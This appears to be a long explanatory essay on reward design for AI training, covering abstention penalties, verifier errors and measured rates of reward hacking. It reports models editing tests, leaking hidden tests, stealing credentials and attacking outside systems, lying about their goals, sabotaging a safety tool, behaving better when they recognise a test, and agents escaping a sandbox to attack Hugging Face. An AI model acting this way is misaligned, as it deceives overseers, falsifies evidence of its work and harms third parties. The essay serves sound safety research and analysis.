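System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain more about how a model behaves than about how its reward was calculated. Independent tests have the same limit. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan measured reward hacking in 25 scenarios and found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the gap comes from cleaner environments, heavier penalties or something else. Gemini 3.8 Flash also belongs to Google's lighter range of models, so it isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's flagship.

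No laboratory appears to have published the following for a current frontier model:

- **Miss rates during training.** The needed figure is d for each kind of violation, measured at several points in a run.
- **Penalty weights.** Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a detected exploit scores the same as an honest failure or lower.
- **False alarms in the reward.** These determine how heavy a penalty can be before honest work stops paying.
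- **Overlap between the signals.** In DeepSeek-R1, no safety model scored the reasoning problems. The share of agent rollouts that now receive both judgements is unknown.
- **Human reading.** The companies don't say what fraction of rollouts a person reads, or how often that person overrules the grader.

The closest thing to a public detection figure comes from a test in which OpenAI ran the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The result is encouraging for an attack of this kind, but OpenAI had already studied the attack when it built the monitors.

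## Can vetoes stop a model from stating falsehoods?

A veto cancels the reward for a successful result. Most of the harms that laboratories' graders look for can accompany success, but a wrong answer to a checkable question already earns nothing, so a veto has no reward to cancel. A model that doesn't know the answer can therefore make one up without losing any reward. To discourage that, the reward for a false answer must be lower than the reward for saying "I don't know".

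### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) blames this partly on grading, and compares the models to students who guess in an exam because a blank earns no marks. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a chance p of being right earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date would be right about once in 365 times, so under this grading it would still score better on average than abstaining.

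Group-relative training reinforces the guesses. Suppose a model attempts a question sixteen times, abstaining in eight attempts, guessing wrong in seven and guessing right in one. The advantages are again 3.87 for the correct guess and −0.26 for each wrong guess or abstention. In total, the eight guesses gain 2.07 and the eight abstentions lose 2.07, so training makes guessing more common even though seven of the eight guesses were wrong.

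Some ignorance is unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts after pretraining should be at least the fraction of those facts that appeared only once in its training data, give or take small corrections. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, for example, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong.

They mainly object to how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a software repair passes its unit tests. The paper analyses incentives and does not train a model, but training experiments are consistent with its analysis. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites AbstentionBench, a benchmark on which training models to reason often made them worse at declining to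 answer.

### Setting a price on false answers

Suppose a veto now takes away λ for a false answer, while abstaining still earns 0. Answering earns, on average:

p − (1 − p)λ

This is positive only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with λ = 9 it is 90%. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used the same method.

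Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold t in the question itself and setting the penalty to t/(1 − t). (They print a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) A pharmacist and a quiz player would want different thresholds, and a model trained with one unstated penalty can't suit both. If the instructions state the threshold, the same model could learn to answer more cautiously for the pharmacist than for the quiz player.

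### When the reviewer misses a falsehood

The threshold of λ/(1 + λ) assumes that the reviewer catches every false answer. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share d of them and credits the rest as correct. A false answer then earns 1 with probability 1 − d and loses λ with probability d, so answering earns:

p + (1 − p)[(1 − d) − dλ]

If a claim has a 10% chance of being true, a reviewer catches half of all falsehoods, and λ = 1, then the part in square brackets is 0 and the claim earns 0.1 on average. Asserting it therefore earns more than abstaining, even though it is probably false.

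Rearranging the formula shows that answering increases the model's expected reward when p is above 1 − 1/[d(1 + λ)]. If d(1 + λ) is 1 or less, this holds for any claim with a chance of being true.

| Share of falsehoods caught (d) | Threshold, λ = 1 | Threshold, λ = 3 | Threshold, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 44% | 72% | 89% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

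A developer who knows d can raise λ to compensate. With d = 0.5, a λ of 7 brings the threshold back to 75%. But d varies between kinds of claim, so a single λ might make the model careful about dates, which are easy to check, and careless about explanations of why a company failed.

False alarms limit how large λ can be, as they do for agents. With λ = 9 and a reviewer who wrongly rejects 10% of true answers, even an answer certain to be right earns zero on average.

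### Separate rewards for right, wrong and "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty in group-relative training. A correct answer earned 1, a false one −1 and an abstention 0, which is the scheme above with λ = 1. A second version of the model earned 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. (Group-relative training treats these rewards the same as 1 and 0, because it only compares rewards within the group.) The models answered factual questions, in some runs with retrieved web pages, and another language model checked the answers.

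With three rewards, an abstention gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group. If eight attempts include one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −0.5 and both abstentions score above it. If five answers were right and one wrong, the abstentions would score below the average. So the model learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone having to work out beforehand what it knows.

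Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%, as does setting λ to 1/3 and 3. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG, the question set used for training and testing, with web pages available.

| Training | Answering pays above | Correct | False | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
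| Two rewards | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three rewards, −0.5 for abstaining | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three rewards, 0 for abstaining | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three rewards, 0.5 for abstaining | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Training with two reward levels made the model more accurate but almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the exam analogy. Training with three levels, with zero for abstaining, led to about half as many false answers as training with two. The difference was largest on questions that almost no method could answer, where the three-level model abstained 84.5% of the time and the two-level model answered nearly all of them falsely.

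### What caution costs

Switching from two rewards to three reduced correct answers by 3.7 per hundred questions and false ones by about 20. That is worthwhile if a false answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removed another 6.1 correct answers and only 3.6 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true in medicine, but probably not in trivia.

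Adding the third reward reduces correct answers more when the model knows less. Without web pages, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 22.7% of questions correctly before training, 28.6% after training with two rewards, and 18.6% after training with three, averaged over four sets of questions. False answers fell from 70.6% with two rewards to 12.9% with three, so the extra caution still prevented far more false answers than correct ones.

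An unreliable checker can be much worse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule-based program, false answers fell to 3.6%, but the model gave no correct answers and abstained on the remaining 96%. The program probably raised false alarms by rejecting correct answers in unexpected wording. This is the inaction trap that Li and Shi found with badly designed penalties, and a developer who tracked only the rate of false answers would have missed it.

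Training a model to abstain on some questions can also make it abstain on tasks it does well. One of the comparison methods fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to every question it had failed in 256 attempts. That model then abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with three rewards abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

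Long answers make the choice harder, because one response can contain many claims. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with any falsehood in it as an error. Suppose a model is 95% sure of each of twenty independent facts for a biography. The chance that all twenty are right is only 36%, so with λ = 1 the model does better to abstain than to include them all. With thirteen facts the chance is 51%, and it does better to write the biography. A veto on the whole response therefore favours short biographies, even though each omitted fact was probably true. Vetoing individual claims would avoid this, but the reviewer would have to check each one.

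Models can also hedge instead of abstaining, as Claude Mythos Preview did by adding many warnings. If every sentence has a warning, readers can't tell which sentences to doubt.

### Stating confidence instead of staying silent

Damani and colleagues had the model give an answer along with its confidence, q, a number between 0 and 1. The reward is:

R = O − (q − O)²

The second term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence gets −0.01. The model's average reward is highest when it reports its true chance of being right, p. That average is then p², so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

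With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to grade forecasts, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right and an honest q of 0.5 scores about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a q of zero scores 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with background paragraphs, after deleting some of the paragraphs needed to answer. They measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, then repeated the test on six other sets of questions.

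| Training | Correct, training task | Confidence gap | Correct, other tasks | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Outcome reward only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Outcome reward and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On the training task, the Brier score nearly closed the gap with little loss of accuracy. On the other tasks, it roughly halved the gap, while training on outcomes alone widened it. Asking the outcome-trained model to think about its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing the gap on the training task only from 37 points to 34. Even with the Brier score, the gap on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 21 points, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes expressed high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

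Wei and colleagues point out that even a perfectly calibrated model will state falsehoods if it always answers. But a user who can see the model's confidence can ignore any answer below a threshold they choose, so the developer doesn't have to choose one λ for everyone.

A follow-up paper, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), trained a model to list several possible answers with a confidence for each. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, it might give tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On medical cases, the list covered more of the correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer with its confidence (a coverage score of 0.77 compared with 0.65), but its first answer was right less often (43% compared with 55%). A list like this is more useful to a doctor deciding which tests to order than to someone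 who will act on the first answer.

Confidence rewards depend on the reviewer's accuracy as much as penalties do. If the reviewer approves all true claims and half of all false ones, a claim with a 10% chance of being true has a 55% chance of approval. The model would learn to report 55% confidence in that claim instead of 10%.

### Falsehoods that only an expert would spot

All these experiments relied on questions with known answers. In the billing example, developers can check part of the agent's report against the command log, which would show whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run. (Developers can also reward an agent separately for admitting misconduct.) But if the agent writes that the forty deleted records were duplicates that nobody needed, only someone who knows the company's customers could tell that this is false.

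*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed what can happen when training rewards answers that merely look right. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model of human judgements, either on this task or on chatbot answers in general. In the other, the model wrote programs and received a reward if they passed the two easiest unit tests, because the researchers had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. The programming task therefore used an outcome reward with a weak verifier.

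The researchers then hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. They paid more for correct judgements. Training barely made the models' work more correct, but people approved it more often. The table shows how often people withheld approval from wrong work.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
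|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of judgements on this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, model of general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These percentages are estimates of d for time-limited human reviewers. After training, people caught about a third of the wrong answers to questions, fewer than the half they would have caught by tossing a coin. If they had issued vetoes with λ = 1, any claim with a chance of being true would have been worth making. Even with λ = 3, the threshold for making a claim would have been at most 28%, compared with 75% under a perfect reviewer.

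The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort. But the programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their mistakes misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from rewarding wrong answers that looked right, not from reinforcement learning itself.

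A reviewer could refuse credit for any claim they can't verify. That would help with claims the reviewer doubts, but a reviewer who feels certain of a false claim would still give credit. After the model's training, people accepted more wrong answers to the reading questions with 100% confidence.

The models had 7 billion parameters, and the judges had little time and no expert help, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The later experiments by Wei, Damani, Puri and their colleagues don't settle this, because they compare answers with references and don't measure how easily people are misled. False reports still occur in more capable models, as the case of GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

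Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their detector did little better than guessing. A similar detector had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The model Wen and colleagues tested had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it to, so the poor result is a reason for caution about training models with lie detectors.

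## Why does rewarding outcomes produce strategies nobody asked for?

Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and training produced programs that were harder to read and that people wrongly approved. Critics of outcome rewards argue that such results will recur, because almost any check accepts some wrong solutions and a policy that learns from the check will tend to find them. If they are right, the third premise of the case for splitting the feedback is false, because the outcome reward, which is supposed to supply only ability, would also produce violations for the veto to catch.

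### How an exploit becomes a habit

An agent finds an exploit while exploring, and reward makes the exploit common, which is how the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker. When a verifier checks the outcome, the exploit only has to get past the verifier.

In a well-known early case that OpenAI described in 2016, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes the boat among early exploits that simple systems found more or less by accident. Recent language models also reason explicitly about how to fool a grader.

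An exploit can start out very rare. Suppose one in a thousand attempts at a hard repair passes by cheating, and no honest attempt passes. A group of 64 rollouts then has about a 6% chance of containing a cheat. The cheat is usually the only rollout in its group that passes, which gives it an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for a pass in a group where half the rollouts succeed. Group-relative training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks the policy can't yet do.

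### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this process makes a model worse at its task. They sort responses into correct, rejected, and hacked, where a hacked response is a wrong one that the verifier accepts. They assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct response, and that training moves smoothly towards higher reward, without the random noise of a real run.

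Correct responses and hacks that fool the verifier earn the same reward, so training raises their combined probability, regardless of how much of it comes from hacks. Suppose that at first 40% of responses are correct and 10% are hacks, so the verifier accepts 50%. Later, 32% are correct and 48% are hacks, so it accepts 80%. The average reward has risen by more than half, even though fewer responses are correct.

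Let s be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let g, h and n be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make correct, hacked and rejected responses more likely. Moya and colleagues show that s grows whenever:

(h − g)·(g − n) + s‖h − g‖² > 0

The first term, called leakage, depends on how the model represents the task. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common because each accepted hack contributes to the next update.

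In the simplest case, a model chooses among three answers, one of each kind, and each has its own adjustable score. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2s, so hacks increase relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of what the verifier accepts. A language model's answers share parameters, so the threshold can be lower. In one of the paper's simulations, which used simple choices and no language, correctness kept improving when hacks started at 10% of accepted responses. It improved and then declined when they started at 30%, and declined throughout when they started at 50%.

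### What the verifier's own data cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot detect hacks from the training data if the data contain no information about correctness except the verifier's decisions. They imagine two situations in which the verifier accepts the same responses, but all of those responses are correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The prompts, responses, rewards and parameter updates would be the same in both, so any monitor using only these records would raise the alarm equally often whether or not there were any hacks.

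Knowing that some responses are hacks doesn't help, because the records still don't show which ones. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the records alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct responses. The standard penalty for drifting from the starting model also has this limitation.

The proof is about guarantees, so it allows for any pattern of errors that fits the verifier's decisions. A real reviewer brings outside knowledge, such as that a program shouldn't edit its own tests. But a reviewer who vetoes only harm doesn't supply information about correctness. If a billing program passes its tests but miscalculates a rare kind of discount, a reviewer looking only for deletions and lies would let it through.

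Moya and colleagues propose auditing particular accepted responses to check whether they are really correct. Their method adjusts the policy to make the audited hacks less likely, but first removes any part of the adjustment that would slow the rise in accepted responses. At the moment of the adjustment, every reduction in hacks is matched by an equal increase in correct responses. The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's reward.

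They tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% responses that the verifier would reject.

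After 20 rounds of group-relative training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted response and applied their correction, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter gave 95.2%. Partial auditing probably worked because the hacks all used the same trick, so catching one helped against the rest. The auditor also made no mistakes, which is much easier when checking digits than when checking a company's software.

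### How often models cheat

Moya and colleagues had to teach their model the hack, but larger models find exploits on their own. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often they do this, using programming tasks that no honest attempt could pass. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the written specification, for example by expecting 3 where the right answer was 2. They also told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so every pass counted as cheating.

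GPT-5 passed 76% of the realistic software repairs whose tests had one wrong expected value, but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with the same kind of fault. When the repairs had two tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. Some models edited the tests. Others returned an object that counted as equal to anything, or counted a function's calls so that it could return different answers to the same input.

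Stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating much more on the puzzles than on the repairs. On puzzles with contradictory tests, it cheated up to 92% of the time under looser wording and 1% under the strictest. On the repairs, stricter wording reduced its rate only from 66% to 54%. Instructions can even increase cheating. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and in 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

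Newer models also cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests in which a model had to hack into a simulated system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model attempted to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model.

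These are lower bounds, because AISI used a language model to find the cheating and it may have missed some. Asking the models directly was even less reliable, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and the studies in Rogero's survey have conflicting results on this. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

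Cheating can make it hard to tell what a model is able to do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its practice submissions to reveal the secret tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

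| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but it could choose between them because it had looked for the cheating. An outcome reward automatically counts any cheat that its verifier accepts as a success, as in the last row.

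A model's measured cheating rate depends on the test. For Claude Opus 5.5, Gray Swan's figure is 4.1%, but the rate is 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and about 30% on an unfinished benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Comparing models on the same test is more informative. On CheatBench, the next best model after Opus 5.5 was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

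A low rate of cheating may also mean that a model has recognised that it is being tested. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same sentence, the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. METR similarly said that a sudden improvement in future models could mean they had learned to evade detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour.

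### From cheating to wider misconduct

Cheating on tests is a bigger problem if it affects a model's other behavior. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

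The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also developed behaviours that nobody had trained it to show. It began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When someone asked about its goals, it listed hacking Anthropic's servers in its private reasoning, then decided to give a harmless-sounding lie. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

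Anthropic then tried ordinary safety training with human feedback. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming work. If a developer applies safety rewards to conversations and outcome rewards to code, as DeepSeek did with R1, good behaviour learned in conversation may not carry over to programming, and tests that consist only of conversations won't reveal the difference.

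Changing the instructions during training worked better. When the instructions allowed the model to exploit the tests, an approach called inoculation prompting, it still learned to cheat but showed far less of the other misconduct. When they strictly forbade it, the misconduct got much worse. The usual explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions learns to be disobedient and deceptive, while a model with permission to cheat learns only to follow slightly odd instructions. Rogero cautions that it is poorly understood why the approach works and that later work has found gaps. Rogero also says the researchers themselves recommend it as one defence among several.

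This seems to contradict *ImpossibleBench*, where strict instructions reduced cheating. But Zhong and colleagues didn't train their models, so they measured only how instructions affect a model's immediate behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured what a model learns when it cheats despite the instructions and gets rewarded. That is a problem for a veto scheme if the developer puts the reviewer's rules in the prompt, because training then rewards the model for breaking an explicit rule whenever the reviewer misses a violation. This resembles the training condition that had the worst results.

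In August 2026, Anthropic reported a larger experiment without the hints. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, which was trained on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, Hacker-Opus stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader.

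Unlike the 2025 model, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when a task had no visible grader or no harmful route to a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. They conclude that its goal was to score well on whatever task it was doing, and that this would have been very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

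Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) calls the result potentially very good news, because the damage stays within graded tasks and doesn't affect the model's general ethics. It also discusses a theory from the writer nostalgebraist that quick habits, such as an irritating writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, but elaborate schemes to win a reward do not. Every day, nostalgebraist uses two models known for cheating on benchmarks, and has never seen them attempt serious deception.

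One person's experience can't rule out something uncommon. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found severe cases of overstating success or avoiding oversight in nearly 2% of them. The boundary is also less reassuring for agents than for chatbots, because Anthropic could get Hacker-Opus to do things it normally refused by telling it that it would be graded, and much paid work looks like a graded task. The billing agent, for example, has a clear goal, visible tests and someone waiting for a result.

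Neither study shows that outcome rewards always have these effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the hints, and Qi and colleagues chose environments they knew to be faulty. Xataka reports that Anthropic's production models did not behave like Hacker-Opus in the same simulations. Anthropic considers reward hacking a plausible contributor to the summer's security incidents but, according to ITmedia, does not claim it is the only cause of such behaviour.

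### Better verifiers and cleaner tasks

The obvious remedy for a verifier that accepts wrong solutions is a better verifier. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored performance on those tasks. Read-only access stopped much of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing code tailored to the tests they could see.

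A second check could look for signs of cheating in the code. Language models used this way caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles and 42–65% on the more complex repairs. No honest attempt could pass these tasks, so with a gate alone, cheating would still earn more reward at any of those detection rates. In the earlier example, a gate with an extra penalty of 1 needed a detection probability of 0.47 on an impossible task. Only some of these monitors would reach that on the repairs.

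Policies also adapt when developers close a loophole. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that let agents look up solutions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agents tried other commands. At OpenAI, agents in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, until it crashed in July 2026. The company fixed the weaknesses and continued training, and within days the agents found another way to communicate through the same system.

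The case for cleaning the training tasks is stronger, at least as a way to prevent the spread to wider misconduct. Hacker-Opus's behaviour appeared only after training on faulty environments, so removing them should remove much of the cause. Moya and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a small initial share of hacks may do little damage. But Anthropic had been looking for such faults for years and still found problems in more than 10% of its environments. Qi and colleagues expect cleaning to get harder as models get smarter, and recommend combining it with monitoring and inoculation prompting.

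### Habits from before reinforcement learning

Another reply is that reinforcement learning gets too much blame. Pretraining data includes descriptions of cheating, and shortcuts also appear in systems that never receive a reward. Rogero describes a medical system trained on labelled X-rays to recognise pneumonia. It learned to identify scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

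In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and tried to produce reward hacking through reinforcement learning, which proved harder than expected. When the researchers trained models directly on examples of hacking, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models went on to hack new problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. So the starting model partly determines whether a hack on one task becomes a general tendency.

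Reinforcement learning still has its own effect. Hacker-Opus started from a model that never launched unauthorised attacks. Rogero also cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured what the grader would reward over its human instructions as training progressed. The two explanations are compatible, since reward can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally. Choosing a starting model with fewer bad habits will probably delay the problem, but a long enough training run gives even rare behaviour many chances to earn a reward.

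### Tasks with no honest solution

Some of the worst cheating happened when models had no legitimate way to succeed. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible cybersecurity task. The model persisted, running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. Every task in *ImpossibleBench* is also impossible to solve legitimately, so its cheating rates probably overstate how often the same models would cheat in ordinary work.

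Zhong and colleagues gave models an acceptable alternative to cheating. They told models to submit a short message asking for human help if they found an error in the task, and doing so ended the attempt. On the repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The two OpenAI models therefore seem to have done much of their cheating because they had to keep trying.

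Models also cheat on tasks that people can solve. In June 2026, the coding company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of software repairs. Rogero reports that an AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Another study in the survey found that models that behaved honestly on standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions. When a model isn't yet good enough to solve a task, it faces much the same choice as it would if the task were impossible.

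Scoring can encourage cheating if an agent that gets caught is marked no lower than one that admits failure. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two colleagues of the test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An agent that couldn't answer a question got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for what the agents did. A gate scores rollouts the same way during training.

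## When does an acceptable result hide harmful means?

Most of the cheating described so far leaves bad work behind, which a better test could in principle reject. But an agent can also produce acceptable work by harmful means. It might take down another company's website or use a password nobody gave it while properly repairing the billing program. The bills would be correct, so even a perfect test of the billing program would pass the rollout.

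### Four kinds of harmful means

Suppose the repaired program needs several years of exchange rates. The agent could collect them by sending so many requests to a small currency website that the site goes down. This would harm a third party, someone outside the task who gains nothing from its success.

Suppose instead that the rates are in the company's own database, in a table the agent has no permission to read. The agent might find an administrator's password in an old file and log in with it, which exceeds its authority even if it breaks nothing. Or it might get permission by falsely telling a colleague that the finance director has approved access.

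Finally, the agent might never find the rates and instead edit the file where the tests record their results, so that a failure appears as a pass. In this case the agent has falsified the evidence of success, and there is no real result behind the score.

| Harmful means | Check of the result | Reader of the final report | Reader of the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a third party | Passes, because the bills are right | Learns that the agent collected the rates | Finds the flood of requests, but perhaps not the outage |
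| Exceeding authority | Passes | Learns that the agent read the rates from the database | Finds the login with someone else's password |
| Deceiving people | Passes | Learns that a colleague granted access | Finds the false message to the colleague |
| Falsifying evidence | Passes, although the repair failed | Reads a claim of success that agrees with the check | Finds the edit, unless the agent has altered the record too |

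A reviewer may miss the harm even with the full record of the rollout. The agent's log doesn't cover the computers where the website went down. The message to the colleague looks like ordinary office mail to anyone who doesn't know what the director said. The reviewer may therefore also need facts from outside the rollout, such as a list of what the agent was allowed to use.

An agent can also combine these means. In the original billing example, the agent exceeded its authority by deleting forty records, then deceived whoever read its report by giving the deletion a misleading label.

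### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described an extreme case of falsified evidence in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. People watch through a camera, and training favours sequences of actions after which the camera still shows the diamond.

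An AI guarding a diamond can earn approval by keeping thieves out, or by letting them take the diamond and leaving a picture of it in front of the camera. The people watching would see the same image c either way, so if their approval depends only on c, the reward f(c) is the same too. A reviewer with a veto has the same problem, because if the image shows a diamond and no sign of trouble, O is 1 and V is 0 whether or not the diamond is there.

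More cameras would help until the system could fool all of them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu were more interested in the information the system itself might contain. To choose actions that fool the camera, it may need to predict what will really happen to the diamond. They considered training a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, using cases where people knew the answer.

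Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. One reports the information the system has, while the other predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the correct answer for training. The three researchers proposed several ways to favour the first kind and found a possible counterexample to each. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so the counterexamples don't show that every practical system would learn the second.

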